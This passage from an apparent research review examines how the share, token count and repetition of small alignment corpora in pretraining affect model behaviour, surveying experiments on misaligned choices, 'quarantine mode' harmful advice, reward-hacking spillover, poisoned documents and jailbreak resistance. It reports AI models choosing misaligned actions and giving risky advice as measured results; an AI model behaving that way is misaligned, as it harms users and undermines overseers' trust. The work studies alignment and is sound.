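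Subsampling also worked on real text. Gu and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies and ten paraphrases of each, then continued training a 410-million-parameter model with this text as 10 percent of the data. Keeping only half of the biographies quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned.

The other remedy, called compact knowledge mixing, adds short versions of the facts to the source. For the Wikipedia biographies, these were lines with little more than a name, a birth date and an occupation. Adding lines that amounted to 10 percent of the original text roughly doubled the frequency of each fact and quadrupled the number of facts learned. At 30 percent, the frequency roughly tripled and the model learned 20 times as many facts. The benchmark score fell by about 1.8 points from its starting level, compared with 1.6 points without the short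 lines.

Subsampling would help less with an alignment corpus whose documents all express the same few ideas. Discarding half of the documents and repeating the rest leaves each idea as frequent as before, and only details specific to the remaining documents become more common. Compact rewriting might help more, since a short statement of a principle uses fewer tokens than a story that illustrates it. However, the tests measured recall of facts such as birth dates, and a model may need the longer stories to learn to act on a principle in new situations.

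### What a threshold does to a fitted law

None of the smooth formulas can represent a flat stretch followed by a bend. Suppose, as an invented example, that the loss on a small source is 3.00 nats up to a share of 2 percent and follows this curve above it:

L = 2 + (0.02/h)^0.5

Dai and Zheng's equations give this shape for b = 1 if λ stays constant. The loss is 2.447 nats at 10 percent, 2.258 at 30 and 2.200 at 50. The true gain from the first 1 percent of data is zero. The next table shows the gain each formula predicts when fitted to runs above the threshold.

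| Formula | Runs in the fit | Predicted gain from the first 1% (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.006 |
| Exponential | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.028 |
| D-CPT, last term only, γ = 1 | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.093 |
| Additive | 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.14 |
| BiMix | 10%, 50% | Infinite from zero; 0.47 between 0.1% and 1% |
| Trees, one split at 5% | 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% | 0 |

The additive law fits all four of its runs exactly, including the zero-share run, but still predicts a gain of 0.14 nats that does not occur. The trees are right at 1 percent only by luck. Their split is at 5 percent, so they also predict no gain at 4 percent, where the true gain is 0.29 nats.

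Fitting the formulas only to runs below the threshold causes the opposite error. If all the runs have shares between zero and 1.5 percent, every run has a loss of 3.00 nats, plus or minus seed noise, and each formula predicts almost no gain at any share. At 10 percent, that prediction is off by 0.55 nats. The developer might abandon a corpus that would have lowered the loss by 0.18 nats at a share of 3 percent.

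Even a formula that places the threshold correctly for the proxy runs would need adjusting for a larger model. If the threshold is 2 percent in a proxy run with 70 million parameters and falls with model size as it did for the biographies, it would be about 0.14 percent in a model with 700 million parameters. A 0.5 percent share could then have a clear effect in the larger model despite having none in any of the proxy runs.

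## Does the effect follow the share, the number of tokens or the number of repetitions?

Whether the effect follows the share, the number of tokens or the number of repetitions depends on the content of the small source. The distinction hardly matters at a single training length, because doubling the share of a fixed corpus also doubles the tokens seen from it and the number of passes over it. The three measures no longer change in proportion when a developer moves from a short proxy run to a long target run.

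### One share, three different doses

Take an alignment corpus of 50 million tokens at a share of 0.1 percent. A proxy run of 5 billion tokens sees 5 million tokens of it, a tenth of one pass. A target run of 5 trillion tokens sees 5 billion, or 100 passes. The developer can make the proxy resemble the target more closely, but only by giving something up, as these calculated figures show:

| Run | Share | Unique tokens in the corpus | Tokens seen from it | Repetition count |
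|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 5 trillion tokens | 0.1% | 50 million | 5 billion | 100 |
| Proxy with the same share | 0.1% | 50 million | 5 million | 0.1 |
| Proxy with the same share and repetition count | 0.1% | 50,000 | 5 million | 100 |
| Proxy with the same number of tokens seen | 100% | 50 million | 5 billion | 100 |

The third row cuts the corpus to about 50 documents of 1,000 tokens each, which can't cover many situations. The last row leaves no room for any other text. A proxy a thousand times shorter than the target therefore can't match it on every measure, and the developer has to know which measure matters most.

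### What the laws assume

The exponential law of Ye and colleagues uses only the shares. Its constants apply to only one model size and one training length, so predicting the effect in a longer run requires a separate scaling law.

BiMix multiplies a factor for the share by a factor for the number of training steps, so a given increase in share lowers the predicted loss by the same percentage in a short run as in a long one. The predicted loss would depend only on the number of tokens seen from the source if the exponents on share and training steps were equal and the constant C were zero.

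Ge and colleagues based this form on plots in which the curves for different training lengths were roughly parallel on logarithmic scales. Their shares ranged from 0.07 to 73 percent, and their mixing experiments are among the few with a source below 0.1 percent. On two held-out mixtures of the Pile, the average R² was 0.97, but the worst source had an R² of 0.79. They do not report how the error depends on the share.

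The additive law of Shukor and colleagues has separate terms for the mixture and the training length, so a given change in share changes the loss by the same number of nats at any length. Their joint law lets part of that effect shrink as training gets longer. Both laws assume an endless supply of new text from every source, which they call "unrealistic when training with very scarce, high-quality sources".

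Dai and Zheng come closest to using the number of tokens. Their full model for the loss on one source is:

L = c x^(−b) + A(Dh)^(−a) + E

The first term is the loss from skills the model lacks the capacity to learn. It depends on the shares and the model's size, but not on the training length D. The second, a noise term, depends on Dh, the number of tokens seen from the source. If a is 0.3, for example, a thousandfold increase in training length removes 87 percent of the noise term and leaves the capacity term unchanged.

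Their derivation assumes that the model sees each example once. In the target run above, Dh is 5 billion but the corpus has only 50 million unique tokens, so the model sees each example about 100 times. Their comparison of fitted laws is also weak evidence that the effect follows the number of tokens rather than the share, because all 64 models trained on 25 billion tokens, which makes Dh the share times a constant.

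### A law that counts repetitions

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* proposes a law that includes the size of the corpus. It first converts repeated tokens into an equivalent amount of new text:

equivalent tokens = U × [1 + r_1(1 − exp(−(r − 1)/r_1))]

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the repetition count, and r_1 is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. With an invented r_1 of 15, 20 passes over a corpus are worth about as much as one pass over 12 times as much unique text, and 100 passes are worth about as much as one pass over 16 times as much. The last 80 passes together add about as much as new text four times the size of the corpus.

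The law then multiplies the equivalent tokens by τ, the value of a target token relative to a generic one, and adds the generic tokens to get the effective data. The predicted loss falls as a power of the effective data, plus a separate penalty that grows linearly with the share. This law predicted losses late in training better than three alternatives.

The law has two drawbacks for a rare source. It requires at least one full pass over the corpus, so it cannot be applied to the 5-billion-token proxy run, and it treats target text as a more valuable kind of generic text. In the 5-trillion-token run, with r_1 = 15 and τ = 10, adding the alignment corpus increases the effective data by only 0.06 percent, so the law predicts almost no benefit. If the corpus contains something that the web text lacks, the prediction could be badly wrong.

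### Equal repetitions at different shares

The biography experiments of Gu and colleagues suggest that the effect follows the share. Longer training did not make up for a low share, and among models that saw each biography equally often, those trained at higher shares recalled more. Research on maliciously inserted documents instead suggests that the effect follows the number of documents, because a nearly constant number was enough across model sizes.

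*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) helps to separate the effects of share, token count and repetition for another kind of content, mathematics and code. Wang and Kanamori mixed web text with 100 million tokens from Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematics and code. The next table combines two of their experiments on models with 50 million parameters and shows losses on held-out mathematics and code, averaged over three seeds.

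| Share of mathematics and code | Total training tokens | Repetition count | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 billion | 8 | 0.795 |
| 20% | 4 billion | 8 | 0.748 |
| 80% | 2 billion | 16 | 0.788 |
| 40% | 4 billion | 16 | 0.748 |
| 80% | 4 billion | 32 | 0.978 |

At a fixed share of 80 percent, the loss varies by 0.19 nats, so the share alone predicts it poorly. At a fixed repetition count, which here also fixes the number of tokens seen, the loss varies by only 0.04 to 0.05 nats. Runs with lower shares do better because they contain more web text or train for longer.

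This is the opposite of the result for the biographies, where more web text between exposures reduced recall. A likely reason is that web text helps a model predict mathematics and code but contains nothing about where an invented person was born. However, the lowest share in this comparison is 20 percent, so it is weak evidence for the size of the difference below one percent.

More exposure also isn't always better. In the three runs of 4 billion tokens, going from 8 to 16 passes made no measurable difference, and going from 16 to 32 raised the loss by 0.23 nats. The runs were the same length, so the increase did not come from longer training alone. Wang and Kanamori note that they can't attribute it to repetition alone either, because the runs with more mathematics and code also had less web text.

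### How many repetitions help?

Stronger evidence for the repetition count comes from *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. In its main experiments, researchers mixed English web text with German corpora of 50 million to 1 billion tokens. The loss on held-out German began to rise at about the same number of repetitions of the German text, whether the repetition came from a higher share, a smaller corpus or a longer run.

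The benefit of a corpus also depends on its size, since larger corpora reached lower losses even when each was repeated its best number of times. The same study found that models could usefully train on scarce text 15 to 20 times when it was part of a mixture. In earlier work on training with a single source, repeated text kept nearly its full value for only about four passes. The researchers attribute the difference to the generic text in the mixture, which delays overfitting by continuing to supply new material.

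The best number of passes over a corpus depends on the corpus size, the computing budget and the model size, but it can vary much less than the best share. For the 50-million-token corpus, the best share was 9.5 percent for a 101-million-parameter model and 1.9 percent for a 539-million-parameter one. The researchers trained models on about 100 tokens per parameter. If those shares apply to full-length runs, they correspond to about 19 and 20 passes. Using the 9.5 percent share for the larger model would mean about 100 passes.

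If training length does not grow with the model, larger models do best with fewer repetitions. In *Repetition Mismatch*, where every target run had about 3.7 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 24 at 30 million parameters to 5 at 1.17 billion. Wang and Kanamori fixed the target corpus at 80 percent of training, so each extra pass also lengthened the run. The next table gives the best of the seven repetition counts they tested on PubMed (biomedical text) and Caselaw (court decisions).

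| Model parameters | Best count, PubMed | Best count, Caselaw |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 48 | 48 |
| 50 million | 32 | 32 |
| 80 million | 16 | 24 |
| 200 million | 12 | 12 |
| 520 million | 8 | 12 |

Training a 520-million-parameter model with the repetition count that worked best at 80 million parameters raised the loss by 0.85 nats on PubMed and 2.49 nats on Caselaw. Both increases are very large compared with the likely effect of a rare source, so a developer shouldn't simply copy a repetition count from a small model.

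According to Wang and Kanamori, *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* finds a mild increase with model size when tokens per parameter stay fixed. The results are compatible if larger models tolerate less repetition and longer training makes more repetition worthwhile. When model size and training length grow together, these two effects may roughly cancel, as they appear to do in the German experiments.

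To choose the number of passes for a larger model, Wang and Kanamori measured how the loss for each of seven options changed between 35 and 80 million parameters, extrapolated those changes and kept the three most promising options. The shortlists included the best of the seven at both 200 and 520 million parameters. But a fixed shortlist of 8, 12 and 32 passes did equally well, so these tests do not show that the extrapolation was necessary.

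If 20 passes were also right for the 5-trillion-token run, the 50-million-token corpus should have a share of only 0.02 percent. At 0.1 percent, the target run would make 100 passes over the corpus instead of 20, while the proxy run would cover only a tenth of it. Raising the share might then improve the proxy's results even though the target run would do better with a lower share. Applying the 20-pass figure here extrapolates far beyond the tested models, the largest of which had 1.17 billion parameters, and the figure concerns loss on held-out text rather than behaviour.

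A developer can add new text instead of repeating existing text. The German study's companion experiment compared training on the best 1 percent of a web collection with training on a larger set drawn from the best 10 percent. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 nats with the smaller set and 2.33 with the larger. If the same holds for alignment text, writing more documents of slightly lower quality could help more than another 20 passes over the best ones.

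### Matching repetitions in a proxy run

*Repetition Mismatch* tests shrinking the corpus by the same factor as the training run, a simple way to keep the repetition count the same in a shorter run. The researchers mixed FineWeb, a web collection, with WikiText, about 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles. They looked for the WikiText share that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText after 3.74 billion training tokens. The proxy runs were a sixteenth as long, about 232 million tokens.

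For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best share in the full-length runs was 15 percent WikiText. Proxy runs with the whole corpus favoured training on WikiText alone, an error of 85 percentage points. Even at that share, the short runs made only two passes over the corpus, so they couldn't show the harm from repeating it more often. The error fell to 10 points when the proxy runs used only the first sixteenth of the WikiText documents. On PubMed, the same change reduced the error from 70 points to 15.

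As an alternative to matching repetitions, the researchers fitted a straight line to the best repetition counts at several training lengths and extended it to the target length. With two lengths, the error on WikiText was 9 points, about the same as with the single matched proxy. With four lengths, the error fell to 1 point, but the runs for each tested mixture then used 94 percent as many tokens as a full-length run. Matching repetitions needs only about 6 percent, which is its main advantage.

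The method failed for the smallest model, at 30 million parameters, where the error was 55 points with matched repetitions and 25 without. The researchers explain that this model needs many passes over the corpus, so a shortened run that matches the number of passes includes too few unique tokens. An alignment corpus could cause the same problem at any model size because it is small. A sixteenth of a 50-million-token corpus is 3.1 million tokens, compared with about 7.3 million for WikiText.

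The researchers tested shares in steps of 5 percentage points, so they tested none between zero and one percent. They also measured loss only on the curated sources, so they would have missed any worsening in the model's predictions of web text. The results are good evidence that a proxy with the wrong repetition count can give a bad answer, but they don't show that matching the count makes predictions accurate for a rare source.

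### Which quantity to hold fixed

The evidence supports different choices for different content:

| Content | What to hold fixed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated facts | The share, with the same set of facts | Fairly strong for invented biographies, but mostly at shares well above one percent |
| Text that the model will see many times, in a field where web text also helps | The repetition count, with a check for changes in model size | Moderate: experiments on several corpora agree, but none shows that it works below one percent |
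| Text that the model will see less than once | The share, with runs of several lengths to measure the effect of more tokens | Weak: mainly theory and fits that do not isolate the number of tokens |
| A narrow response that a few documents can teach | The number of documents | Moderate across model sizes for malicious documents, unknown for alignment text |

An alignment corpus can belong in more than one row. Holding the share fixed is the safer choice for a developer's exact rules, which may behave like unrelated facts. For a general principle, the number of times each document is repeated may be the wrong measure, because the same idea can appear in thousands of documents that are each used only once in training.

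## What have pretraining runs with small alignment corpora measured?

Most pretraining experiments with small alignment corpora compared one amount of alignment text with none. This comparison can show that a corpus changes a model's behaviour, but not how the effect varies with the amount of text. A few experiments from 2026 used three or more amounts, but none of them supports a formula for predicting effects when the corpus is less than one percent of the training data.

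The researchers also mainly measured how often a model chose or wrote a misaligned answer, not the loss that a mixing law predicts.

### When amount and timing change together

Tice and colleagues gave their 6.9-billion-parameter model 5 billion tokens of alignment documents in pretraining and another 500 million in midtraining, a later stage with 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. They tested it on 4,174 questions in which an AI system must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and were the basis for the alignment documents. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

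Two more models received only 500 million tokens of alignment documents. One received them during midtraining, and the other in an extra final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which repeated midtraining data. The last column of the table gives the results after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, with the models prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| When the model saw alignment documents | Tokens | Share of the whole run | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
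|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.09% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.09% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, the models in the table with 0.09 percent alignment text did better than the model with 1 percent, probably because documents seen late in pretraining have a stronger effect, at least until post-training. Post-training changes the models' ranking. A formula that contains only the share of alignment text can't represent the effects of timing or post-training.

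The comparison between "never" and "throughout" holds the timing fixed but includes only one non-zero amount of alignment data. For a tenth of that amount, a straight line predicts a misalignment rate of 41 percent on the article questions, and a curve that follows the square root of the share predicts 33 percent. The rate would be 9 percent if a tenth is enough for the full effect, and 45 percent if it is below the threshold for any effect. All four curves fit the two measurements exactly.

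Tice and colleagues also tested their models every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining and found that misalignment rates typically reached their final level early in the stage. They take this as some evidence that much less data would have been enough. By the first checkpoint, a model had seen only about 84 million tokens of alignment documents in midtraining. But the model was also adapting to multiple-choice questions during this stage, and the learning rate was changing, so the checkpoints aren't equivalent to separate runs with different amounts of alignment data.

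The average score on seven capability benchmarks was 49 percent without alignment documents, 47 percent with 0.5 billion tokens of them and 45 percent with 5.5 billion. Each condition had only one run, so it is unclear how much of this difference was due to chance.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, controlled more carefully for the amount of text. They used a language model to write short first-person comments, or reflections, on about a tenth of their pretraining documents. Each reflection assessed the preceding text against a written set of values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added up to 2.7 billion, or 0.55 percent of a 500-billion-token mix. The researchers trained models of 3 billion parameters in five ways:

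- on the ordinary documents alone;
- on the same documents, but with no training on the harmful ones;
- with reflections throughout pretraining;
- with the same reflections only in midtraining;
- with the reflections in both places, so that the model saw each one twice.

The third and fourth models trained on the same tokens, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model given reflections throughout training chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one given them late. Late reflections did no better than ordinary training on the dilemmas, but they worked at least as well as reflections throughout training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

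One model was trained on the reflections twice, which provides a second non-zero dose of about 1.1 percent. It performed about as well on values as the model trained on them once from the start. It resisted jailbreaks better than that model, but so did the model trained on them only in midtraining, which suggests that the timing mattered more than the extra dose.

Adding documents early in training therefore gave better results on the dilemmas in this experiment, while adding documents late had the larger effect on the base models of Tice and colleagues. The two experiments differ in their documents, tests and post-training, so they don't settle which stage is better. But they show that a description of a dose should include when the documents were added as well as their share of the data.

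The measured effect also depends on the amount of later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.8 percent on a test of compassion after training on about 3,000 documents, while a model trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40.4 percent. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction data, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 percent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. The paper suggests that this effect may have faded, while the one Tice and colleagues found persisted, because the model was trained on the documents after instruction training.

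### Experiments with several amounts

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of doses on a single model. They wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed training data without also learning to misbehave. They trained a model of 120 billion parameters on documents about AI systems that give harmful answers in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a newly invented token, and behave well everywhere else. They then finetuned the model on harmful advice with a prompt that put it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

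The experiment used nine amounts of quarantine documents, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. The first column of results shows how often the model gave risky advice, and the second shows the average of six broader tests of misalignment. The first row shows results for a model that had the same finetuning but no quarantine documents.

| Quarantine documents (tokens) | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
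|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| 10 million | Little effect | Little effect |
| 300 million | 26% | 19% |
| 1.8 billion | 38% | 26% |

The best result was at 300 million tokens. Every amount from 100 million upwards did clearly better than none, but at six times the best amount, about half of the improvement on risky advice disappeared. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models have trouble learning conditional statements from documents of this kind. Every document describes bad behaviour and restricts it to quarantine mode, and with enough repetition the behaviour may become more salient than the restriction. They have not tested this explanation.

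Neither an exponential nor a power function of the amount would fit this reversal. The horizontal axis also shows a number of tokens rather than a share. In the main experiment, half of the midtraining data was quarantine documents and half was repeated pretraining text. If every dose used that ratio, the share within midtraining was always 50 percent.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, also mixed their documents one to one with ordinary text, and varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. One corpus described clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. A control model received the same number of tokens of unrelated text. They then finetuned all the models on cases where the charter and the price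 lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two lead to different choices.

In the larger models, more midtraining text generally strengthened the intended motive, but only weakly. In the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, Baines and colleagues found no effect at any dose. Their figures for that model show how easily a rate can produce a false dose curve:

| Tokens | Charter choices before finetuning: charter corpus | Same: cheapest-crew corpus | Charter choices after finetuning: charter corpus | Same: cheapest-crew corpus | Same: control |
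|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 6% | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| 5 million | 11% | 17% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 million | 13% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 9% |

Before finetuning, charter choices rise from 5 to 13 percent as the amount of charter text increases, but they rise just as much with a corpus that teaches the opposite motive. They rise because more of the answers are readable, which increases choices of every kind. About three-quarters of the charter model's answers were unreadable at 1 million tokens, compared with fewer than half at 50 million. Without the opposing corpus for comparison, the rise could look like the result of a successful alignment intervention.

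One result doesn't fit the summary that the small model never responds. When 2 percent of the finetuning examples favoured the charter, the model with 50 million tokens of charter text followed it in 26 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for the control. With 1 and 5 million tokens, the difference from the control was only 1 or 2 points. The result at 50 million tokens may be a real effect that appears only when later training includes a few examples favouring the charter, or it may be chance, since each figure comes from a single training run.

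*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) comes closest to varying the share of alignment documents. The researchers wanted to stop a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks from becoming misaligned more broadly. They mixed about 56,000, 11,000 or 1,500 alignment documents with ordinary pretraining text, making up 50, 10 or 1 percent of the mixture respectively, and kept the total amount of training similar.

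Misalignment was above the baseline at all three shares and slightly higher at the lower shares. If the documents had caused the increase, one would expect a smaller share to raise misalignment less. The effect may already reach its full size at 1 percent, or something else about the additional training may have raised the score. Training a model on ordinary text alone for the same number of steps would help distinguish these explanations.

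Outside natural language, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the fraction of "misaligned" examples in the pretraining data of a small model that learned artificial tasks. The model then learned the aligned version of each task before being finetuned on a narrow set of misaligned examples. For a hard task, the spread of misalignment relative to its strength on the finetuned task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the fraction of misaligned pretraining examples increased. The experiment supports the idea that how much of this data a model sees in pretraining can matter later, but its numbers can't be applied to a text corpus.

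### Can anyone fit a curve to these doses?

The table counts only different amounts of alignment text as doses, not different timings or contents.

| Study | Alignment text | Share | Non-zero amounts | Main control | Obstacle to fitting a curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 0.5 or 5.5 billion tokens | 0.09% or 1% of the run | 2 | No alignment documents | The timing differs too |
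| Minder and colleagues | 2.7 billion tokens, seen once or twice | 0.55% or about 1.1% | 2 | Same documents, no reflections | The second exposure comes late |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | 3 to 5 million tokens | Apparently all of the added stage | 1 | Documents on urban density | One amount |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens | 50% of midtraining in the main experiment | 9 | Same finetuning, no documents | The effect weakens at high doses |
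| Baines and colleagues | 1 million to 1 billion tokens | 50% of midtraining | 3 for the smallest model | Equal amount of ordinary text | Fixed share, mostly one seed |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | About 1,500 to 56,000 documents | 1%, 10% or 50% | 3 | Baseline model | No benefit at any share |

No study in the table supports fitting a mixing law below one percent. Only O'Brien and colleagues tested enough different amounts of alignment data to trace a curve, and their curve covers one model, one kind of document and one finetuning procedure. When they applied the same recipe to two other models, it was ineffective in the one with 30 billion parameters and worked only on the broader tests in the one with 550 billion.

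Even the size of the alignment corpus can be uncertain. *Alignment midtraining for animals* gives 5.12 million tokens in its method description and 3 million in its data analysis, and its document count varies between 2,500 and 3,000. These discrepancies hardly matter when comparing a run with the corpus to one without it, but they would matter when estimating how the effect changes with corpus size.

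One clearer curve comes from post-training, where Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples from zero to 60 percent. The success rate of jailbreaks dropped sharply with the first examples, then fell only modestly further beyond 5 percent. Performance on the moral dilemmas hardly changed at any share.

### Equal amounts of different text

Tice and colleagues tested whether corpora of similar size have similar effects, as they would if the share determined the effect. They added each of two collections of stories to midtraining. One consisted of 5,219 classic works, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. It had 881 million tokens, about 1.7 percent of the midtraining data. The other consisted of 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character named only by a special token. It had 346 million tokens, about 0.7 percent.

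Both story collections did much worse than the 500 million tokens of documents about high-stakes choices. Those documents reduced misaligned choices on the article questions from 31 to 2 percent in a model whose pretraining data had almost no other discussion of AI. The larger story collection had nearly twice as many tokens as the documents, so a formula based on share of the pretraining data would have ranked it above them.

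Tice and colleagues give several possible explanations:

- The successful documents resemble the test. They describe the same sort of high-stakes decision, although the improvement on the textbook questions shows that a document about the exact scenario isn't necessary.
- Stories spend many of their tokens on plot, scenery and other characters, so they contain less information about how an AI system should behave.
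- A model of this size may be unable to apply an example from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision.

The collections also appear to differ in document length. The rewritten classics average about 169,000 tokens each and the new stories about 12,000, while the successful documents average roughly 740, so 500 million tokens hold about 680,000 of them. The larger story collection had more text but less than a hundredth as many documents, and perhaps far fewer distinct decisions.

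The stories about the special character had some success. When the researchers told the model that it was this character, it made fewer misaligned choices than a model trained on unfiltered data. But the story model's training data was filtered, and filtering alone had reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent, so the stories may explain only part of the difference.

Other comparisons hold the amount of text roughly fixed and change the content:

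| Study | Change in content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, 5.5 billion tokens | AI systems behave well, or badly | Misaligned choices on article questions fall by 36 points, or rise by 6 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 300 million tokens | Quarantine mode covers unsafe behaviour, or harmless topics such as baking | Risky advice falls by 32 points on average, or by 9 |
| Baines and colleagues, 50 million tokens | With worked examples of charter decisions, or descriptions only | Charter choices rise from 22% to 65%, or to 37% |
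| *Alignment midtraining for animals*, same template | Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok-4-Fast | Compassion scores of 46.7%, 38.4% or 37.3% |

Minder and colleagues found the same in smaller models. When they replaced the first-person reflections with third-person ones or summaries, the models followed the written values about as well as a model with no reflections.

The results for harmless topics also show why a run with no added text can be a misleading baseline. O'Brien and colleagues got a 9-point improvement from documents that did not discuss unsafe behaviour, so more than a quarter of the average improvement from their safety documents could come from some general effect of training on a marked context. For the animal documents, the closest comparison is a corpus on urban density made in the same way. The animal model scored 11 points higher than the model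 trained on that corpus. This difference is a better measure of what compassionate content adds than the animal model's 36-point lead over the question-and-answer model, which was trained on far fewer tokens.

The effect of a corpus can also depend on what is measured and when. The alignment documents of Tice and colleagues greatly changed the answers to questions about AI risk, but made little difference on a standard test of five broad personality traits. The effect of their misalignment documents reversed after post-training. Before it, the model that saw these documents throughout made more misaligned choices than the model without them. Afterwards it made fewer, 21 percent compared with 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

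A constant fitted for "alignment text" would therefore apply only to the text, test and point in training used to fit it. The share still matters, since a corpus has no effect at a share of zero, but the share is a poor predictor of the effect when the content differs.

### How small an effect can a rate show?

A rate of chosen answers has sampling error. If a model gives misaligned answers at a rate p on n independent questions, the standard error is:

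√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a rate of 30 percent on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 2 points if the errors are independent, and less if both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.

The corpus of Tice and colleagues had an effect of about 36 points at a share of 1 percent, which is large enough to see without a calculation. If the effect were proportional to the share, 0.1 percent would give 3.6 points. With their 2,671 article questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, so they could probably detect that effect. A share of 0.01 percent would give 0.36 points, and reducing the standard error to half that effect would take about 150,000 independent questions.

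Test questions are rarely independent. Many in this test come from the same articles and concern the same few risks, such as deception or power seeking, so 2,671 questions carry less information than the formula assumes. Repeating the questions doesn't fix this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* ran its test 30 times, which brought the standard error down to about 0.3 points, but the test has only 26 questions. If each question were a single pass or fail, a score of 50 percent would have a standard error of almost 10 points as an estimate of performance on similar questions.

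The published error bars often measure another kind of variation. Tice and colleagues report how much the result varies across eight ways of presenting each question. For the model trained without alignment documents, the standard error was about 2 points, which implies that results from single formats typically differ from the average by around 6 points. A developer who used one format to test the model trained without alignment documents and another to test the model trained with a small share of them could easily mistake a difference between formats for an effect of the documents.

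Random seeds also add noise, which these studies barely measure. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat runs, and Minder and colleagues and Baines and colleagues mostly did one run per condition. O'Brien and colleagues incidentally provide a rough indication, because they trained two models on separate samples of 300 million tokens. One model gave risky advice in 21 percent of cases and the other in 26 percent.

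Two runs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of about 5 points, however many questions the researchers asked. An effect of 3.6 points would be indistinguishable from that noise, and reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about eight runs at each dose. The rise from 26 to 38 percent between 300 million and 1.8 billion tokens is larger than the noise, but not by enough for me to rely on its exact shape.

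Rates also can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the model that saw alignment documents last made misaligned choices on 0.9 percent of questions, so more of these documents could hardly have improved its score. A curve fitted to such results would flatten because the rate was already close to zero, even if the model's preferences were still changing.

### Why predicting the documents better need not change behaviour

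The clearest evidence that a model can know a text without following it comes from Baines and colleagues. A large model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it in 90 percent of the test cases. Changing 164 of the 8,192 finetuning examples to favour the cheapest crew lowered that figure to 13 percent. In conversation, the two versions knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to endorse it.

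In another experiment, a model that reasoned in writing before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word, though it had seen those phrases only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The model had retained the text, so its loss on charter documents may well have been low.

Minder and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model learns and what it does. Their reflections improved choices in the moral dilemmas when the post-training data had the same style and values as the reflections, but the advantage largely disappeared with ordinary post-training data. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so they had the same loss on the reflections before post-training.

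Changing the wording of a prompt can affect behaviour as much as changing the dose. The main model of O'Brien and colleagues gave risky advice in 21 percent of cases when the prompt called it an AI assistant, and in 51 percent when the prompt also said, in ordinary words and without the special token, that it was in quarantine mode. The model has a single loss on held-out documents, but its behaviour varies with the prompt across most of the range between a successful intervention and no intervention.

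The animal study did measure validation loss. The question-and-answer data had the lower loss, but the model trained on it had the lower compassion score. Loss on two kinds of text is not strictly comparable, because short answers can be easier to predict than long reports. Even within one kind of text, a model that learns more may not behave better. The model trained on 1.8 billion tokens of quarantine documents very probably predicted such documents better than the one trained on 300 million, but it behaved worse.

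## How should a sweep for a rare source be designed?

A sweep for a rare source should vary that source's share and keep everything else as constant as possible. It needs repeated runs at zero, several small shares and a few large ones. Most published sweeps are designed to find the best overall mixture, but parts of them are still useful.

### What existing designs offer

The halving scheme of Ye and colleagues starts a source at the largest share its text can fill without repetition, then halves the share at each step. Nine halvings take a source from 50 percent to just under 0.1 percent, and four of the ten shares are below 1 percent.

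Halving is meant to spread the losses evenly, but whether it does depends on the true curve. On curve A from the earlier example, which is steep near zero, each of the nine halvings raises the loss by 0.03 to 0.09 nats. On curve B, which is an exponential like Ye and colleagues' law, the first two halvings each raise the loss by more than 0.08 nats, while the last two together raise it by less than 0.005 nats.

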